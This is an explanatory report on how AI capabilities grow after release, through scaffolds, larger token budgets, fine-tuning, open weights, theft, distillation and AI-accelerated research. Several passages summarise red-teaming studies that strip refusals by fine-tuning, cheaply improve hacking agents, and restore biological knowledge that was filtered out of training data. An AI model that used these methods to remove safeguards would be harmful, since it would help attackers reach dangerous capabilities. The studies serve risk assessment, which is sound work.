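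For the Claude models, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from longer thinking. Gains multiply, so half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. The longer thinking took much more compute, since the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The split is rough because Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added.

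Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2026 models, and the measure may be losing its meaning. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to train an ordinary model many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so a very large gain would mean comparing the enhanced model with one that nobody could build. Davidson and colleagues had already found the measure useless for tasks that no model can do without a scaffold, such as running code and reacting to the result, which many hacking tasks require.

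### Hacking puzzles on a budget of $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker with little money could improve an AI agent that solves hacking puzzles. They assumed the attacker gets no help from experts or stronger models and learns only whether each attempt worked. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, and the main test was 36 puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The attacker could use a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for eight hours, at a total cost of less than $36.

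In a single attempt, the model solved 58% of the puzzles on average, or about 21. The best method within the budget, which had the model revise its own instructions after each failure and try again, raised this to over 81%, or about 29 puzzles. Simply repeating the attempts, letting each one run longer, and fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful runs each produced large gains too. However, too much fine-tuning made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

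The headline figure compares one attempt with several, so part of the gain comes from extra chances. For plain repetition, Wei and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds from n recorded runs, of which c were successful:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 3 of 12 runs succeeded, the probability of at least one success is 25% with one attempt and about 75% with four, although the model has not become better at the puzzle.

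Whether extra attempts matter depends on the target. An attacker who has copied a program to his own computer can attack the copy a thousand times. If a login page locks the account after a few failures, he has to improve the agent in advance, by fine-tuning it or redesigning its scaffold. Wei and colleagues found that such preparation takes more computing, so under a small budget the biggest gains came where an attacker could retry freely. Their result is good evidence that a test with fixed settings can greatly understate what the same model will do for a persistent user. But they tested a modest model on easy puzzles, so it is weak evidence that $36 would pay for a serious cyber attack.

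Testers differ widely in how many attempts they give a model at each puzzle. OpenAI reported results for o3 and o4-mini with 12 attempts, Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes used 10 for o1. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, then publish evidence that it has stopped.

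### Larger budgets for stronger models

The point where extra tokens stop raising the score is much harder to find with the models of 2026. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests the institute ran in parallel with Irregular. Older models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so they largely wasted the extra tokens. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

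Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million adds about 22 points, and adding another 22 would take a billion tokens. Each further gain is therefore more expensive, but the early ones are cheap. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the first 10 million tokens. For an attacker, $10 is trivial, and even if only one run in 20 works, each success costs about $200. A tester pays far more in total, because reliable results require many tasks and several runs of each.

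A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains why tests with small token budgets underestimate what models can do. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. According to AISI's fitted relationship, a task eight times as long needs roughly four to eight times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no AI could do it.

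The limit also changes the 80% time horizon:

| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The strongest models in the study | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The last figure is uncertain. It exceeds the longest task in the set AISI used in May, so it probably depends partly on the curve AISI fitted to the results. It is clearer that newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, which also makes progress look faster. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

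AISI can't say exactly how much of these gains comes from the models rather than from its scaffold, which compresses the history of a long run so that the model can keep working. But as prices fall, ordinary users will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded users can afford now, so a skill can spread without anyone changing the model.

### One model, two scores

Results from a set of harmless games show how much difference a scaffold alone can make. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that on 3 September 2026 the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

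With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

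| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out again what it had already understood. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. A regulator who looked for improvements by watching for higher inference costs would have missed this one.

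Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because a determined user will choose the harness that works best.

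### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

A sceptic can reply that a large gain on games or mathematics is weak evidence of a similar gain on weapons work, because an enhancement that greatly improves performance on one benchmark often does nothing on another. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, human judges preferred the result so strongly that Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 3,900, but the same training brought no improvement on many other language tests. Reasoning models scored essentially no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. That figure probably understates the problem, because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with easily checked answers, and reasoning models do best on those.

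More inference compute has similar limits. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack with defence by calculating how completed runs would have scored if the testers had stopped them at $0.80. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, spending beyond that point gave agents more chances to explore and recover from mistakes, and success rose. On BOTS, a contest for security analysts, the extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. AISI suggests that gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, larger budgets may currently help attackers more than defenders, at least on tasks like these.

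The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about biological weapons from a gain on a mathematics test. It is much weaker for hacking, because AISI measured the effect on the dangerous tasks themselves. However, those tasks did not include active defenders, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the scaling may not hold for all software tasks. The gains may well be smaller in biology, where feedback is slow, but AISI considers this an open question.

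A narrow gain can also be enough to cause harm if it helps with the step that limits an attacker. Because gains on one task may not carry over to another, each enhancement should be tested on the dangerous task it might affect, rather than assumed not to help.

### Leaving a safety margin

A model that fails a dangerous task in a test may still be able to do it with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound. They recommend that developers test with the best enhancements available and introduce safeguards at a score below the level they consider dangerous. This leaves a safety margin for enhancements that nobody has tried yet.

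Anthropic built the margin into the pass mark in its 2023 safety policy. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore have triggered the safeguards with an overall success rate of 5%, by succeeding 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Anthropic presented these numbers as deliberately cautious.

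A developer could also calculate the margin from compute-equivalent gains. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* finds that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose scores on a test of some dangerous skill rose at the same rate, and the danger began at 60%. A developer who expected enhancements worth a tenfold increase in compute before the next test would bring in safeguards at 48%, and one who expected a hundredfold increase would do so at 36%. Epoch AI's range for reasoning models is 1 to 100 times, so the trigger could be anywhere from 36% to 60%. With a trigger at 36%, the developer would restrict many harmless models, while a trigger at 60% would leave no margin.

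A better way to set the margin would be to measure how much old models have improved. A developer could retest several models it tested a year ago, using today's scaffolds and budgets, and set the margin near the largest rise in scores. If the scores had risen by between 3 and 20 points, a margin of 20 would have covered every case. This margin would be based on results rather than assumptions about compute, but it may still be too small, because AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones.

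The size of the margin also depends on how long it has to last. A company that controls access to its model can test it again in six months, watch how customers use it and withdraw a risky feature, so its margin has to cover only the enhancements found in those six months. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this, and the margin has to cover every enhancement anyone ever finds.

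Setting a margin always involves some forecasting, and the forecasts are poor. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a study connected with SaferAI, concludes mainly that there are too few data to predict how much enhancements will add over time. It also relies on an "average task" that it describes as ill-defined. The combined effect of even known enhancements is hard to estimate. Three enhancements that each have a gain of 5 would have a combined gain of 125 if their effects multiplied, but only 5 if they all fixed the same weakness. On the GPQA trend, those combined gains correspond to 25 points and 8 points. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, but found too few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together.

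New enhancements are harder still to predict. Davidson observed in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that many of them come mainly from researchers thinking of new tricks, without large computing experiments, so forecasters can't predict them by counting chips, as they can with large training runs. Other people can repeat a test and find its mistakes, but they can't check a forecast about unknown methods until somebody has invented those methods. Forecasts are therefore better suited to deciding how soon to test again than to establishing that a model is safe or dangerous.

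Forecasts are more reliable for an enhancement that testers can already measure. AISI is working on ways to predict a model's performance at large inference budgets from runs at smaller ones. It is also working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough for testers to see whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. This could reduce the part of the margin that covers inference compute, but a new scaffold or fine-tuning method could still raise performance at every budget.

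## What happens once weights are released or stolen, or outputs are copied?

Tools, fine-tuning and larger budgets improve a model that somebody already has. A model's abilities can also reach new people when the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or another company trains its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. In each case, the recipient gets capabilities that someone else paid to develop.

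### Publication, theft and distillation

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the file has every skill the model learned in training, without paying for the training. They still need hardware to run the model, and the largest models need a lot of it. The copied model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply because they run on the developer's servers.

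Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. The developer can take down its own download page, but people can still get the model from any other page that hosts it.

Theft transfers the same file as a public release, but at first to far fewer people. It can still be more dangerous, because a thief can take a model that the company has decided not to release, perhaps an early version with no training to refuse requests. The thief may lack the scaffold and the engineers' know-how, which can make a large difference to what a model achieves. But the developer may never discover the theft, and if it does, improving security won't recover the file. It is hard to know how often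 models are stolen, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose it.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its parameters. A company might send a rival's model millions of programming problems and train its own model on the answers. The company still needs a pre-trained model and a lot of computing power, but it saves much of the work of working out what good answers look like. It gets only what the rival's model outputs, so if that model reliably refuses to build exploits, its answers add no exploits to the training data. General programming skill still transfers, though, and hacking skill may follow from it, as seems to have happened in Mythos Preview.

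| Route | What the recipient gets | What it saves | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | All the parameters, for anyone who downloads them | The whole cost of training | No |
| Theft | The same, possibly from an unreleased model | The whole cost of training, and the wait for a public model | No, and it may not notice |
| Distillation | Skills that show in the outputs | Part of the cost of data and post-training | It can block further copying, but the new model keeps what it has learned |

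Anthropic published a statement in 2026 about large-scale distillation. The company sells access to its models and loses customers to cheap imitations, so it has a commercial reason to describe copying as a danger to the public. The complaint may still be true, but much of the evidence for such claims is in a company's own usage records, which outsiders can't inspect.

Distillation doesn't have to pass on everything the original model can do. O'Brien and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers distilled small models of up to 500 million parameters using only filtered data. The distilled models lacked the unwanted skill, and it stayed suppressed after a modest amount of hostile fine-tuning. But a copier who wants the dangerous skills, or doesn't care whether the new model has them, has no reason to filter the data.

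### OpenAI attacks its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They reasoned that tests of the released version reveal little about what attackers will do with it, because attackers can change it.

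The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from the danger level for fine-tuning to matter.

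The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The training made a substantial difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it had learned more. On OpenAI's own tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on all the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though its lead was often small or within the noise.

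The cyber training made little difference. The fine-tuned model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set, which is practical only where an attacker can retry unnoticed.

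OpenAI also tried a small distillation, training gpt-oss on successful runs on hacking puzzles from a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. The training didn't help. This is some evidence that a few hundred worked examples aren't enough to transfer a difficult skill, but we can't infer much from it about what a company could gain by copying millions of answers across many subjects.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open models, without substantially advancing them. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

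The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it but did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses of the study make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers didn't try putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had removed before pre-training. They were also OpenAI employees judging an OpenAI product, although SecureBio's involvement reduces that concern.

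The cyber result is more dated than the biology result. Most of the failures the researchers saw were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, and developers have since trained newer models to do better at these things. A team that repeated the exercise on a 2026 open model could not assume that cyber training would again add almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

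They also recommend judging the absolute risk of a release as well as the risk it adds. If each open model is compared only with those already available, risk can drift upward in small steps, as it can with any moving baseline. This drift matters more for open weights than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If users can train away refusals, a developer could try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the open research group EleutherAI and from AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, identical except for the data and the safeguards.

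Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list connected with biological threats. More than 91% contained too few of these terms to matter and were kept. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the rest. In the milder version, a small language model read the suspicious documents in the last part of the training data and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

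The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that a model could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

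The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of material that had been removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these failed even when the researchers trained the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, but the same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

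A filtered model can still use information that someone else supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A user could find such a passage with a search engine and supply it in the same way. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, blocked this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that also used fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who finds the passage can read it without the model's help, so the model may not add much in that case.

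Filtering training data also does little to control a model's behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters can remove exact scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or to help with a crime does not depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering works better for biology than for hacking, where much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

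Filtering out only some of the biological text in a model's training data may not reduce its knowledge of biology. OpenAI roughly halved the biological text in several of the datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology.

### Biological models and the price of putting knowledge back

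Developers of specialised biological models rely on filtering too. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works with DNA sequences, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In 2025, two teams tested whether fine-tuning could restore what was missing.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that how well training on some viruses carries over to withheld ones depends on how closely related they are. After less than an hour of training on some species, on a single AI chip, the model handled a withheld species from the same genus about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. For a withheld genus from the same family, the model improved by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another, even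 with far more training.

The same team measured how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations. After fine-tuning, the correlation between its rankings and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). That is still weak, but close to the score of a comparable protein model trained without filtering out these viruses. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals inside Evo 2 before any fine-tuning, so the filter had not kept out everything relevant.

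Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect humans partly restored the capabilities of concern, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI concludes that filtering slows adversaries down but doesn't block them.

Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in the data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their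 performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

The cost rose with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much computing as one with 650 million parameters. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would take up to about $8,000. That would deter casual individuals but few organised groups.

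The language models of O'Brien and colleagues look much sturdier than the other models discussed here mostly because the teams used different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues compared 10,000 steps with the few hundred that had defeated earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues consider an attacker's budget, and estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would also cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker had suitable data.

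That condition may matter more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biological text they used for their attack came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But protein and genome sequences are mostly in public databases, so filtering a biological model's training data protects little as long as anyone can download what the developer left out. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because training on other families of viruses wasn't enough to make their models good at a new one.

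None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how a better prediction about a viral protein translates into biological risk. The studies show that the safeguard can be removed with few resources, but they can't show how dangerous the models are without it.

### A lead of about four months

Even if a company never publishes its best model and nobody steals it, other developers eventually publish one as good. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, calls the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it the "policymaking runway". NTIA considers restrictions on open weights most effective before open-weight models catch up, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation.

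In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the interval had averaged four months since the start of the year, based on its general capabilities index. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The gap varies a good deal around the average. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities if developers tune the models towards the tests. But the May figure may already be out of date. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that two newer open models, GLM 5.3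 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic its money.

A four-month lead is modest for hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete in AISI's tests doubles every 4.7 months, so if open models trail by four months there as well, closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. Someone limited to open models can still do a great deal, and four months later can do what closed models do now.

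Restricting a closed model therefore gains a few months, and the value of the restriction depends on what people do in that time. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first, those companies could use the time to find and repair flaws. Four months is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years needs more time. Most defences against biological attack, such as new vaccines or laws on DNA synthesis, take longer still.

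Restricting access to a closed model is meant to exploit its lead over open models, but it can also lengthen that lead. If open developers keep up partly by distillation, which means training on the outputs of closed models, the restriction makes those outputs harder to get. It doesn't affect developers who keep up through their own research. Theft can eliminate the lead overnight, so protecting the weights can itself be a reason to delay a project.

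### Should governments restrict open weights?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions on open-weight models would address the wrong problem. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, says the real weakness is fine-tuning, which also affects closed models. In one experiment he cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

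He also expects a ban to move the risk elsewhere. People who lose access to open models may turn to unofficial copies, or to foreign suppliers that Western regulators can't monitor. His evidence comes mainly from restrictions on AI chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of them. He adds that a ban would hurt much of the world. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so for many governments an open model is the only advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves.

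A ban on open weights would also make work harder for defenders and researchers. A security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. Wei and colleagues could examine Evo 2's filter closely because anyone can download the model, and they found it weaker than its developers might have hoped. NTIA worried that a ban would cut off this sort of evidence. In a report written when Meta's Llama 3 was new, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for later models.

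The reply is that a mistake with open weights is permanent. If a company discovers that customers are stripping the safeguards from a closed model, it can screen their training data, close their accounts or end the fine-tuning service that same day. Gomes is right that both kinds of model can be broken, but the publisher of an open model has no such remedies. A government can delay a release for six months and then allow it, but it can't undo a release it has already allowed.

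That reply is convincing when a model has a skill that could enable mass harm and that no other open model has. It is much weaker for a model like gpt-oss, which added little to what people could already download. Restricting models like gpt-oss just as tightly would place the same burden on researchers and poorer countries for almost no reduction in risk.

Gomes's point about displacement is also strong, though chips are an imperfect comparison. A model file is far easier to smuggle than a chip, so people are more likely to evade a ban, but a smuggled chip is useful only if there is already a model to run on it. If no country allowed a certain kind of model to be published, there would be no file to pass around unless someone stole it or published it anyway. The leading open models come from several companies, many of them Chinese, so a restriction in one country would leave companies elsewhere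 free to publish. NTIA accepts that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement.

Gomes proposes to put controls into the hardware instead, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body roughly like the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would let people keep open models while making the most dangerous uses harder. But replacing the chips already in use would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that the proposal raises problems for civil liberties. Fine-tuning runs that cost less than $100 would be especially hard to detect, because they need so little hardware that they look like ordinary computing jobs.

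## How much does using AI in AI research speed up the rest?

Copying passes on skills that some model already has. A company can also use its newest model to finish the next one sooner, so any dangerous skills the next one has will also arrive sooner.

### A pathway inside one company

Most dangerous skills show up when developers test the model that has them. If a model does well on hacking tests, for example, its developer can restrict it. Skill at AI research is harder to catch because its effect appears in a later model. An AI research assistant could fail every hacking and biology test and still speed up the development of a successor that passes them, so a developer that ran only those tests would miss the danger.

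The speedup also begins before a model is released, when outsiders can see the least. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anyone who followed Anthropic only through its product launches was seeing an older generation of models. California's law requires large developers to report regularly on risks from using their models internally, but no agency has to approve that use.

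Much of the help is mundane. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher describes how people used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and how they try far more of them with AI.

Companies publish several measures of how much they use AI in AI research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that this work could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI wants to have an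 AI system that can advance research on its own by March 2028.

These figures describe who does the work. To learn how much sooner a better model arrives, we also need to know how progress depends on research effort.

### When does the loop speed itself up?

Economists who study innovation often use a short equation for this, and the research group Forethought has applied models of this kind to AI:

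growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing. If A doubles, the same chips can train a model that used to need twice as many. The growth rate of A is proportional, such as 50% a year. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort turns into progress. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

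If λ is 0.6, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.2 times the effort, since 3.2^0.6 is about 2. The faster pace doesn't last, because A rises faster and further improvements get harder sooner. Human researchers can keep a steady pace only if their total effort keeps growing.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Better software means more and better AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation gives

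growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without any extra people or chips. If λ is smaller, each improvement still helps with the next one, but too little to make up for the growing difficulty. (Forethought's papers usually combine the two exponents into a ratio, r = λ/β, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1.) With invented values, and a first doubling of A that takes a year, the next ones take this long:

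| Doubling of A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |

With the values in the first of these columns, the doubling time of A shrinks so fast that A becomes infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so the equation must fail before then. It can help us judge whether progress would speed up from here, but it is a poor guide to where progress would end.

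### Chips and the work that people still do

The calculation assumed that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose effort depends equally on thinking and on computing for experiments, so that R is the product of their square roots. If AI multiplies the thinking while the chips stay the same, R rises only with the square root of A. The exponent in the accelerating case then falls from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so a shortage of computing can make progress slow down even when λ is above β.

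Better software may loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of A halved that compute, the limit would disappear. But some experiments have to be large, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one.

Partial automation also limits the overall speedup. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast programming, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Once AI has sped up the tasks it can do, further speedup depends on its learning new ones.

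A speed-up of 1.8 is still large when people do half the job themselves. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR made the related criticism that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to estimate how much coding agents speed up researchers, using Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output. If programming took half of a researcher's time and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant programming could only double the output of code, so an eightfold rise doesn't fit those assumptions. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

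Kwa's result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Code that takes almost no effort to write may be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's note reports that in their own work, easier coding lets people try more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and according to the note, only Claude checked the mathematics.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. AI could still speed up research a lot at a company that keeps buying chips and hiring, even though progress would fade if the company stopped doing so.

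### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, data on headcount and AI use, and about fifteen interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

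METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

The speed-up that Anthropic estimated when Mythos Preview appeared in April depended heavily on the chosen starting point, and the data available then also allowed a simpler explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic training a much larger model was a more plausible explanation than AI making its researchers three times as productive. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

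A single large model would produce one jump, after which progress should return to its old pace. METR could examine the models that came next, which were not available to the public. According to Brinsa, those models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It covers only the possible error in each model's score and leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and statistical assumptions. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

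METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

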